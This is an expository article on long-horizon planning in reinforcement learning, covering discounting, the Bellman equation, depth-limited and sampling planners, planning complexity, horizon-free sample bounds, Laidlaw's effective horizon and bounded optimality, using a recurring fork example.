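# Short-Sighted Rewards and Long-Horizon Planning in Agents with Limited Resources

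## What are rewards, planning horizons and resource-bounded agents?

Long-horizon planning means choosing actions now for results that arrive many steps later. Researchers study it with a simple model in which an agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run, not at any one moment. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains such agents by trial and error.

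An agent can miss the best long-run plan for two reasons. It may lack the computing power, memory, data or accurate picture of its surroundings needed to find that plan. Or its rewards may favour a different plan, because they are given for early results or because the agent gives late results little weight. The two are easy to confuse because they can produce identical behaviour.

### Markov decision processes, returns and discounting

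The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). In the notation of Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, it has five parts:

- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s;
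- a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018) treat this as a requirement that the state contain everything about the past that affects the future, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans. When its battery runs low, it can search, wait or go back to recharge. Searching earns a point per can but may drain the battery, in which case the robot has to be rescued and loses 3 points.

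An even smaller MDP, with no randomness or hidden information, isolates the problem of delay. An agent at a fork at time 0 can either take 1 point immediately and stop, or walk on and earn nothing until time n, when it receives 10 points and the run ends.

The return is the sum of the rewards along a course of action, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

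At the fork, taking the point returns 1 and walking returns 10γⁿ, so for any γ between 0 and 1, walking is the worse choice once the delay n is long enough.

*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) explains that discounting serves two purposes. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the run has no end, and it encourages the agent to reach its goal sooner, because with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The discount factor can also represent the probability that the run continues after each step, so that it ends with probability 1−γ. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward and is usually called "myopic".

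The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the discount horizon (many papers call it the effective horizon), and it roughly measures how many steps ahead the agent gives weight to. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value. For a stricter measure, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a formula for the number of steps that hold all but a fraction ε of the total weight, which is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. For ε = 1% and γ = 0.99, this is 459 steps.

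### The Bellman equation

The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows that policy from there on. The optimal value function, V*, gives the expected return if the agent acts as well as possible from there on. It satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward the best action earns now plus the average discounted value of the states that action might lead to. This replaces the sum of rewards over the whole future with the reward from one step and a single number for everything after it.

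An agent that knew V* could therefore act optimally by looking one step ahead. For each action, it would calculate the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state the action leads to, then pick the action with the largest total. It wouldn't need to look further, because V* at the next state already accounts for everything that can follow.

Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a five-by-five grid and γ = 0.9. Ordinary moves earn nothing, and bumping into the edge loses 1 point. Any move from square A earns 10 points and puts the agent on the bottom row. Any move from square B earns 5 and puts it in the middle row. From the square between A and B, a step towards either one earns 0, so the immediate rewards give no reason to prefer A. But V* is 24.4 at A and 19.4 at B. Multiplied by 0.9, these give 22.0 for stepping towards A and 17.5 for stepping towards B, so the agent should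 step towards A. The 24.4 is the 10 points earned at A plus 0.9 times 16.0, the value of the square where the agent lands.

All the difficulty of long-range planning is therefore in obtaining V*, since an agent that has V* doesn't need to look ahead. Agents without V* need a substitute for it.

### What an agent can lack

If the agent knows the whole MDP, it can compute V* by value iteration. It starts from any guess, puts the guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. Chen and colleagues show that each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Value iteration is trivial for the fork but infeasible for most problems of interest, because it assumes that the agent knows the dynamics accurately, that it has enough computation to finish, and that the states have the Markov property. Sutton and Barto say these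 three assumptions are rarely true in practice. Backgammon meets the first and third, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving the equation for it would take thousands of years.

A resource-bounded agent cannot, in general, find the optimal policy because of its limits. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) make this precise by comparing sets of possible agents. An unbounded designer can choose any mapping from histories to actions, while a bounded designer has to choose from a much smaller set, such as all planners that look at most four steps ahead.

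Memory and data can limit an agent, as well as computation. Memory is a limit when there are more states than a table can hold, so the agent has to approximate V* with a formula that has fewer parameters than there are states. Data are a limit when the agent does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate them, as the planners in Sorg and colleagues' experiments do by counting how often each action led from one state to another. If such an agent has never reached the end of the path at the fork, it has no record of the 10 points, and more computation will not provide that information.

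A plan's quality also depends on the accuracy of the model, the agent's internal picture of how the world responds. In another of the experiments, a simulated bird has to fetch worms from alternate corners of a small grid with a dark room in the middle. The room covers two positions, which the bird's location sensor cannot tell apart. The bird plans with no depth limit, but its model wrongly predicts that it will sometimes leave the room on the opposite side from where it entered, so it uselessly enters and leaves on the same side again and again.

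### A planner with limited depth

The usual substitute for V* is lookahead: simulate the next few steps and choose the action that does best within them. Sorg and colleagues define a planner of depth d by a recursion that is the Bellman equation with a stopping point:

Q_d(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q_{d−1}(s′,a′), with Q₀ = 0

Here Q_d(s,a) is the score of action a in state s with d steps of lookahead. The zero at the end sets the value of everything beyond the last simulated step to nothing, so the planner adds up only the rewards at times 0, 1, …, d−1.

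At the fork, taking the point scores 1 at any depth d ≥ 1. Walking scores 10γⁿ if time n falls within the window (n ≤ d−1) and 0 otherwise. When walking scores 0, the planner takes the single point, and would do so even if the prize were 10,000. With n = 5, a planner of depth 5 scores walking at 0, even if γ is raised to 1, while a planner of depth 6 counts the prize.

Replanning does not help at the fork either. In receding-horizon planning, the agent plans several steps ahead, takes only the first step and then plans again. This often corrects a plan as new rewards come into range. But at the fork, the agent's first step is to take the point, which ends the run before it can replan.

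At the fork, the nearby reward leaves a shallow planner worse off than no reward would. Sorg and colleagues studied planning depth in a foraging task with three corridors, where a planner needs up to 8 steps of lookahead to reach food. A shallower planner that is too far away scores every action at 0 and picks one at random, so it may eventually find food by chance. At the fork, by contrast, the single point makes the planner choose the wrong branch every time. An agent can reduce the error from the cut-off by replacing the zero at the horizon with a rough estimate of V*, as heuristic search programs do, but the quality of the plan then depends on the quality of the estimate.

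### Four kinds of short-sightedness

People call an agent short-sighted for at least four reasons, which have different remedies. Suppose in each case that the prize at the fork is 5 steps away.

A low discount factor is part of the agent's objective. At γ = 0.5, the prize is worth 10 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.31, so taking the point is the right choice under that objective. A faster computer would not change this choice.

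A short lookahead limits what the agent can work out. With γ = 0.99 and a lookahead depth of 3, the agent takes the single point even though the walk is worth about 9.5 by its own objective. More computation would help this agent.

Heavy discounting and a short planning horizon can lead to the same choice, as an example from Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, shows. An agent has three routes. Over a horizon of five steps, they yield 6, 0 and 0 points. With discounting at γ = 0.9 over an unlimited future, they yield 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5. An agent with a five-step horizon therefore takes the first route and one with γ = 0.9 takes the second, while an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward should take the third. At γ = 0.2, the first route is again the best. Someone who watched an agent take it could not tell whether the agent was impatient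 or unable to plan further. The discount factor and the planning horizon are linked, though. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) includes a bound by which, past a certain depth that depends on γ, further steps can change a suitably scaled return by no more than a chosen small amount.

A reward that favours nearby results is a fault in the task, not the agent. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it might find a way to take them even if it loses the game. Making the agent more patient or giving it more computing power does not fix this. In the fork example, suppose the designer cares about the prize but measures only the first three steps, so the reward for arriving is 0. Even a perfect planner with γ = 1 then takes the point.

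Of the four, training that credits only the next step is the hardest to distinguish from the others. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a late reward can strengthen the early actions that led to it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes training that instead adjusts each action only by the reward that directly follows it, which amounts to setting γ = 0 in the training objective. At the fork, such training strengthens "take" by 1 and "walk" by 0.

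An agent trained only on immediate rewards can still act with foresight, because the reward for a single step can take later consequences into account. If an overseer who expects the prize awards 5 points for the first step of the walk, the agent learns to walk, and the foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues build their method on this combination of immediate rewards and an overseer's foresight. They add that long-range behaviour can also appear without such a design, and point to language models, which learn to predict the next token (a short piece of text) but produce coherent paragraphs.

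That last case may not really be training on the next step alone. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that it isn't, because the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, optimises accuracy over the entire sequence, so what it computes early on can help with later predictions. The post uses a separate term, "consequence-blind", to mean that the model's own outputs don't affect the text it learns from. The word "myopic" alone doesn't specify which kind of agent is meant. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses it for a broad class that includes agents with γ = 0, which it calls "time-limited myopic".

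### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

Rewards also differ in how often they come. A sparse reward is zero except on rare events, typically when the agent finishes the task. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps. Murphy compares the two for an agent that has to reach a goal. The sparse reward is 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere, while the dense reward depends on how similar the current state is to the goal. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares dense, semi-sparse and success-only rewards for language-model agents on a single travel-planning task, along with a fourth scheme that moves from dense to sparse during training.

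Reward shaping means adding rewards for intermediate steps to guide an agent towards a goal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + F(s,a,s′)

R is the original reward, F is the addition, and R′ is the reward the agent trains on. F usually comes from someone's knowledge of the task. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) describes shaping as the most straightforward remedy for sparse rewards. If F adds 0.5 points for each step of the walk at the fork, a planner of depth 3 with γ close to 1 now scores walking at about 1.5 and taking the point at 1. It therefore sets off towards the prize, although its calculation still does not include the prize.

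F can take any form, and most forms can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified the only family that never does, in which F is a difference between scores attached to the two states. Once F is added, the agent maximises a different reward from the one its designer cares about. Sorg and colleagues call these the internal and the objective reward, and they measure an agent's success by the objective reward alone.

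Shaping also allows a stricter definition of sparseness than counting zeros. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) calls a reward "potentially sparse" if shaping it with some score on the states would improve an agent that always goes for the largest immediate reward. If no score would improve the agent, then under the paper's other conditions it is already optimal and needs no lookahead. By this definition, the fork's reward is sparse whenever walking is the better choice, because the immediate reward is 1 for taking and 0 for walking, and a suitable score on the states along the path would reverse that order.

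## How much computation and experience does an optimal long-term plan require?

The difficulty of computing an optimal plan usually depends more on how many situations the agent could meet than on how many steps the plan covers. A computer can work out the best course over a million steps if every situation fits in a table, but even forty steps may be too many if there are too many situations to list. The amount of experience an agent needs to learn a plan follows a similar pattern.

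### Tables and compact descriptions

An optimal plan for an MDP can be computed in polynomial time if the MDP is written out as a table listing the probability of each next state for every state and action. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, which computer scientists treat as a rough test of whether a problem is tractable. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis noted in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that known methods already achieved this. They added that the problem is among the hardest in the polynomial-time class, so dividing the work among many processors will most likely not speed it up much. If the agent cannot observe the full state, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which is a much harder class.

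A laptop can run value iteration on a modest table in seconds. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, each round takes about 4 million multiplications, one for each combination of state, action and next state. At γ = 0.99, 459 rounds cover all but 1% of the discounted weight and take fewer than 2 billion multiplications in total.

A planner can find an optimal long-term plan with little computation because all action sequences that reach the same state with the same number of steps left share the same best continuation, which it computes only once. With two actions and 60 steps, there are 2⁶⁰ action sequences, or about 10¹⁸. But with 1,000 states, there are only 60,000 combinations of a state and a number of steps remaining, and the Bellman equation needs one value for each. *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H* (Tseng, 1990) shows that if the transition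 probabilities and rewards stay the same throughout, the time needed to compute a near-optimal plan grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Few interesting problems come as tables, though. Planning programs usually start from a description in a compact format such as STRIPS, where a state is a list of facts, each true or false. Each action, called an operator, has preconditions that must hold before the agent can use it and postconditions that it makes true or false. A description with 60 facts fits on a page, but it defines 2⁶⁰ states, or about 10¹⁸. A method whose running time is polynomial in the size of the table is impractical when the table has that many rows.

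In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if each operator has only two preconditions and two postconditions. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Bylander assumed, as is customary, that they can't be solved in polynomial time, though nobody had proved this when he wrote.

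His argument that the problem needs little memory also shows why solving it this way can take so long. The procedure checks whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another by choosing a midpoint state and checking each half the same way, with a limit of N/2 steps. The halving goes only about log N levels deep and each level stores a few states, so the memory needed is manageable even for a plan with 2ⁿ steps. But the procedure may have to try all 2ⁿ midpoints at every level.

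Plans can get that long only if operators can make facts false. If every operator only makes facts true, a shortest plan has at most as many steps as there are facts. Planning can still be hard, because making one fact true may block an operator that needs it to be false. If preconditions also never require a fact to be false, a planner can find a plan in polynomial time. Finding the shortest plan remains intractable, though, because one intermediate step may serve several goals and the planner has to choose the smallest set of steps that serves them all.

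*Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) builds on Bylander's results to study a very restricted form of STRIPS planning.

Planning is harder when actions have random outcomes. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, use the example of building a sand castle, where digging a moat first raises the chance that the castle survives. Two facts, "moat" and "castle", give four states. A similar description with 40 facts might be twenty times as long, but it would have about 10¹² states. For compact descriptions with random outcomes, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is EXP-complete, which means the worst cases provably take exponential time. The problem drops back to PSPACE-complete if the plan may take only a polynomial number of steps. Littman and colleagues also point out that a valid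 plan may be too large to write down, since it must specify an action for every state that might arise.

### Sparse sampling

Many tasks come with a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a simulator is enough for near-optimal behaviour even if the number of states is infinite. Their planner doesn't try to compute a policy for the whole MDP. It works out one action for the state it is in:

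1. Run the simulator C times on each of the A actions, which gives A × C next states.
2. Do the same from each of those states, and continue until the tree is d steps deep.
3. Give every state at the bottom of the tree the value 0.
4. Work back up. An action scores its reward plus γ times the average value of its C sampled next states. A state's value is the score of its best action.
5. Take the action that scores highest at the top, then build a new tree from wherever it leads.

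This is the depth-d planner of the previous section, except that it averages over C sampled next states instead of summing over all possible ones. C doesn't have to grow with the number of states, for the same reason that a pollster doesn't need a larger sample for a country than for a city. The samples may miss nearly all the possible next states, but the planner only needs to estimate their average value.

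Discounting limits the total error. Suppose sampling adds an error of at most λ at each level. If the values at one level are off by at most α, the scores at the level above are off by at most γ(λ + α). The total error at the top of the tree is then at most λ/(1−γ) + γᵈVmax, where Vmax is the largest possible return. The second term comes from setting the values at the bottom of the tree to zero, and it shrinks as the depth d increases.

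The running time is proportional to (AC)ᵈ, where A is the number of actions, C is the number of samples per action, and d is the depth of the tree. It does not depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with depth. With two actions and three samples each, a tree has about 60 million states at depth 10 and nearly 4 quadrillion at depth 20. The depth needed for a given accuracy grows at least in proportion to the discount horizon, 1/(1−γ). Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 therefore makes the tree at least ten times as deep, which raises the running time to at least the tenth power.

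No computer could run the algorithm with the settings the proof requires. Suppose there are two actions (A = 2), γ = 0.9, rewards are at most 1, and the allowed error is 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible return. The theorem's formulas then give a depth (d) of 79 and about 55 billion samples per action (C), so (AC)ᵈ is roughly 10⁸⁷². The theorem is useful for showing how computation scales, rather than for choosing practical settings.

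Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the planner's computation. The planner can take fewer samples deeper in the tree, where discounting makes errors matter less. One such scheme reduces the running time to the square root of the original. The planner can also merge copies of the same state at the same level, and replace the zeros at the bottom of the tree with any estimates of V* it has.

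They also proved that no planner can avoid the exponential growth without more information. Their proof uses an MDP shaped like a binary tree. The agent starts at the top and goes left or right at every step, and its moves are deterministic. One leaf, chosen at random, gives a reward and everything else gives nothing. Until the planner tries that leaf, every simulator call returns zero, and it learns only where the reward isn't. It therefore needs on the order of 2ᵈ calls, where d is the depth at which discounting has shrunk a reward of 1 to the allowed error ε. For ε = 0.01, that is about 10¹³ calls at γ = 0.9 and about 10¹³⁸ at γ = 0.99.

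The proof depends on a tree in which nothing the agent sees on the way down indicates where the reward is. A rough value estimate, a partial reward or a description of how the tree was made could eliminate almost all of the search. The bound therefore rules out a planner that is fast on every possible simulator, but it does not show how many real tasks resemble this tree.

### How many episodes does a longer task need?

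Without a simulator, the agent has to learn by acting. Theorists usually measure this experience in episodes, which are runs of H steps after which the agent starts again. They compare long tasks with the contextual bandit, a one-step task (H = 1) where the agent sees a state, takes an action that has no later consequences, and collects a reward. Finding a policy within ε of the best in a contextual bandit with S states and A actions takes on the order of SA/ε² episodes. In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that tasks of H steps need at least SAH/ε² episodes, H times as many.

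The comparison needs a common scale for rewards. If each step could give a reward of up to 1, a 1,000-step task could give up to 1,000, and keeping the error within 0.1 would be a far stricter requirement there than in a bandit. The results below all assume that rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 per episode. This is looser than the assumption in many earlier papers that each reward is at most 1/H, which excludes tasks where everything depends on one late reward. The fork meets the looser assumption once we divide its rewards by 10.

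*Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) refuted the conjecture. The method starts with a finite list of policies that contains a near-optimal one for every possible MDP with the given numbers of states, actions and steps. The list is enormous, but the number of episodes needed to test every policy on it grows only with the logarithm of its length, because experience gathered with one policy can help evaluate another. If the learner has recorded many outcomes of action a in state s under one policy, it can replay them to simulate a run of a different policy that also takes a in s. It returns to the real environment only when it is likely to run out of recorded outcomes. The number of episodes then depends on H only through its logarithm.

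The method needs few episodes for long tasks but takes exponential time to run. Over the next six years, researchers reduced the running time and the dependence on S and A, and removed the logarithm. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with logarithmic dependence on H. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) removed H altogether, but its bound is exponential in the number of states. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) replaced the exponential with a high power of that number. The newest paper, *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives a regret bound whose leading term matches the contextual bandit's.

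The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, so the figures in its last column, calculated for 10 states, 2 actions and ε = 0.1, are only good for rough comparison.

| Result | Episodes needed | Dependence on H | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit (lower bound) | SA/ε² | none | 2,000 |
| Jiang and Agarwal's conjecture | SAH/ε² | linear | 2,000 × H |
| Wang and colleagues | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | logarithmic | 1.6 billion |
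| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | logarithmic | 4,000 |
| Li and colleagues | (SA) to a power proportional to S, divided by ε⁵ | none | 10¹⁸, if the power is S |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | S⁹A³/ε² | none | 800 billion |
| Zhou and colleagues | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | none | 8 billion |

For any realistic episode length, the 2020 result gives the best guarantee in the table, even with its logarithmic factor. The later results are of theoretical interest. Zhou and colleagues bound the regret, the total reward lost while learning, by √(SAK) + S⁸A³ after K episodes, again leaving out logarithms. The first term matches the bandit bound, but with 10 states and 2 actions, it doesn't exceed the second until about 3 × 10¹⁶ episodes.

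A thousand-step task needs hardly more episodes than a one-step task, mainly because the rules are the same at every step. A longer episode gives the agent more observations of the same S × A rows of the transition table. The value of a state does change, however, because it depends on how many steps remain. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent with H steps can stay where it is for 1/H points a step, or leave for a single point and then earn nothing more. The best policy stays until the last step and then leaves. A learner thus has H value functions to get right, and a simple argument that treats them separately brings back a factor of log H.

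Zhou and colleagues avoid that factor by using the fact that, when rewards aren't negative, more time can never make a state worth less. If each state's value is rounded down to a multiple of some small number, say 0.01, the rounded value can never rise as the remaining time shrinks, and it can fall at most 100 times. With S states, there are therefore at most 100S + 1 different rounded value functions, however long the episode is. Plain rounding is too crude for the final bound, so they treat values close to the average separately, but the counting idea is the same.

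These results have two limits. An episode of H steps still takes H steps to complete, so total experience grows with H. If the transition probabilities can differ from one step to the next, the agent has to learn a separate table for each of the H steps, and Zhou and colleagues note that some dependence on H is then unavoidable.

More importantly, the theorems hold S fixed while H grows, and in many tasks longer plans mean more states. The path at the fork has a new state for every step of the walk. The binary tree of Kearns and colleagues has about 2ᵈ⁺¹ states at depth d, so a bound proportional to S is exponential in the depth. Zhou and Gu (2022), in *Computationally Efficient Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, give a partial solution. If someone can supply D models whose weighted mixture gives the transition probabilities, and the agent only has to learn the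 weights, the regret depends on D instead of S and only logarithmically on H.

### Laidlaw's effective horizon

These theorems describe learners that explore systematically. Practical deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks, mostly explores by trying random actions. This approach takes exponentially many steps in the worst case, but it often works. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) try to explain why it works on some tasks and fails on others.

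The BRIDGE dataset contains 155 tasks without randomness: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of Procgen (a collection of computer-generated games) and 33 on small gridworlds. It includes a complete table of states for each task, with tens of millions of states in the largest. The tasks last between 10 and 200 steps, and some were cut short to keep the tables manageable. Researchers used the tables to calculate optimal policies exactly and compare them with what two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, learned in 5 million steps.

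In 104 of the 155 tasks, a very simple rule was optimal: choose the action with the best average result if all later actions are random. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

In the fork example, random continuations can replace planning ahead when the path has no exits, because an agent that starts walking reaches the prize whatever it does next. With γ = 1, the rule scores walking at 10 and taking the point at 1, however long the path is. If there are five more places after the first step where the agent must either walk on or leave with nothing, a random walker reaches the end with probability 1/32. Walking then scores 10/32, or about 0.31, so an agent following the rule takes the single point.

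Looking three steps ahead fixes this, even though the problem has six steps. The agent tries every sequence of three actions, following each with random actions. Walking three times leaves only three random choices, so that sequence scores 10/8, or 1.25, on average, which beats the point.

Laidlaw and colleagues used this procedure to define a task's effective horizon. Their algorithm tries all Aᵈ sequences of d actions, follows each with m random runs, keeps the first action of the best sequence and repeats from the next step. For a task of T steps, it uses T²Aᵈm steps of experience in all. The effective horizon is the smallest possible value of d + log_A m, where m is the number of random runs the algorithm needs to find an optimal policy at least half the time. The experience required is then T² times A to the power of the effective horizon, whereas in the worst case it is proportional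 to A to the power of T.

Laidlaw's effective horizon measures how hard it is to discover which action is best. It is different from the discount horizon, which goes by the same name, and all the experiments on BRIDGE used no discounting (γ = 1).

Simple cases show that a late reward is hard to learn from when the agent almost never gets any of it by chance. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, as in the binary tree, the effective horizon is about as long as the task. If every correct action earns a point immediately, the effective horizon is close to 1. It stays close to 1 even if all the points arrive at the end, because random runs still return a higher total on average after a correct action than after a wrong one.

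Over the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN each solved this task in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵. Across the dataset, the bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed, compared with 0.24 and 0.15 for the worst-case bound. PPO's and DQN's results correlated with each other at 0.77, so the effective-horizon bound predicts each algorithm's results about as well as the other algorithm's results do. This bound was worse at predicting how much intermediate rewards would help. On 77 versions of the gridworlds with such rewards added, the correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

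Researchers cannot use the measure to decide in advance whether to train on a new task, because calculating it requires the full table, which is already enough to solve the MDP. The measure also leaves out generalisation, the ability of a neural network to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. On full-length Atari games, where such a table is impossible to build, Laidlaw and colleagues could only compare learning curves. Their simple algorithm beat both PPO and DQN in two of seven games and one of them in three more.

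The first study also left out randomness, which Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the modified tasks, the simple rule still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. Their new algorithm, SQIRL, explores only at random, fits a neural network to the results and then looks a few steps ahead. It solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed. This is good evidence that random exploration with shallow lookahead accounts for much of what deep reinforcement learning achieves on these benchmarks. Tasks where random exploration almost never finds a reward remain as hard as the theory predicts.

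### What should count as success for a limited agent?

A useful standard for agents with limited resources has to be one they can meet. If they cannot find the optimal plan, comparing them with it shows little about how well they use their resources. Bylander began his paper by remarking that "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations", and concluded that intractable theories can't explain intelligence.

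Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a decision-maker who examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches an aspiration level, a threshold for what is good enough. Simon later called this satisficing. The agent doesn't need to list or compare every option, so it can stop long before an optimiser would.

Simon argued in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956) that looking a few moves ahead can be enough in a favorable environment. He imagined an animal that wanders along branching paths and heads for any food it sees. Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point and the animal sees three moves ahead. Each move brings 1,000 new points into view, with about a 10% chance of food among them. If the animal has 100 moves to spot food, it will starve on only about one in 22,000 trips. Much like the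 agents in the easier BRIDGE tasks, it doesn't need to plan more than three moves ahead.

How well satisficing works depends on the threshold, but satisficing doesn't specify how to choose one. At the fork, an agent that aspires to 1 point takes the point at once, and one that aspires to 5 turns it down and looks further. Simon used the example of someone selling a house who sets a minimum price each day. Suppose one offer arrives a day, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each day of waiting costs 2. The best minimum is 80, which yields 80 on average after waiting costs, while a minimum of 40 yields about 67. But finding the best minimum is an optimisation problem, and it requires knowing how the offers are distributed.

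Simon replied that aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are not. This plausibly describes how people behave, but it doesn't help a short-sighted agent, because an agent that has only ever seen single points will learn to aspire to single points.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian kept the idea of an optimum but changed what is being optimised. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they ask for the best program that a given machine can run:

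l* = argmax over l in L_M of V(Agent(l, M), E, U)

L_M is the set of programs that fit on machine M, Agent(l, M) is the behaviour of M when it runs program l, and V is the expected value of that behaviour in environment E according to the utility function U. V already accounts for time spent thinking, because a program that deliberates for too long acts too late and scores badly. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs l*, the program in L_M with the highest V, even if many of its individual choices are mistakes. The bounded designer described by Sorg and colleagues also looks for the best agent in a restricted set.

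Bounded optimality can favour an agent that doesn't plan at all. On a machine that can simulate only three steps, a planner at the fork misses a prize five steps away, while a one-line program that always walks gets the 10 points. Even if some paths are empty, the one-line program does better on average when γ = 1 and more than one path in ten has a prize. Bounded optimality counts knowledge built into the program, which a standard based on the quality of the agent's own deliberation would leave out.

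But the agent's designer still has to find that program. A machine with room for 1,000 bits of code has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs, about 10³⁰¹, and choosing among them requires knowing which environments the agent will face and how often. Under this definition, the agent no longer has to do an impossible calculation, but its designer has to do an even harder one. The designer only has to do it once, though, and has more time and perhaps a bigger computer.

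Russell and Subramanian also offer a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as the best program does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. Programs that meet this weaker standard are much easier to construct and combine. If the computation needed for planning doubles with each step of lookahead, a machine eight times as fast can plan only three steps further ahead in the same time. Those three steps still matter when a choice leads to a reward just beyond the slower machine's planning range.

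The relaxation doesn't remove the need to know the environment. In practice, designers use training to search for a good program, and training favours whatever scores well on the rewards and situations it includes. If the training paths end in prizes, a program that always walks will score best, and it will keep walking on paths that don't end in prizes.

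## How far ahead should an agent look?

An agent with an accurate model and enough computing power should plan with a discount factor high enough that raising it further would not change its choices. But if the agent has learned its model from limited data, it often does better with a lower discount factor, even if its designer scores it only on long-run reward.

### What discounting costs

At the fork, walking beats taking the single point when 10γⁿ > 1. Taking logarithms gives the longest walk that is still worthwhile:

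n < ln 10 / (−ln γ)

For γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2.303/0.1054, or about 21.9, so the agent walks to a prize 21 steps away but not to one 22 steps away. For γ = 0.99, it is about 229.1, so the limit is 229 steps. Both limits are a little over twice the discount horizon. A prize of 100 would roughly double them.

Suppose the designer cares about the undiscounted total. At γ = 0.9, an agent 21 steps from the prize still collects all 10 points, so discounting does not reduce the total. If the prize is one step further away, the agent takes the single point instead, and the total drops from 10 to 1. A discount factor that is too low reduces the total only if it changes the agent's choice, but that change can lose almost all of the reward.

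By the same inequality, the lowest γ at which the agent will walk to a prize n steps away is 10^(−1/n). This is about 0.63 for 5 steps, 0.977 for 100 steps and 0.998 for 1,000 steps. Raising γ above that value doesn't change what the agent does.

### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. David Blackwell showed in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) calls the value of γ above which the optimal policy no longer changes the Blackwell discount factor.

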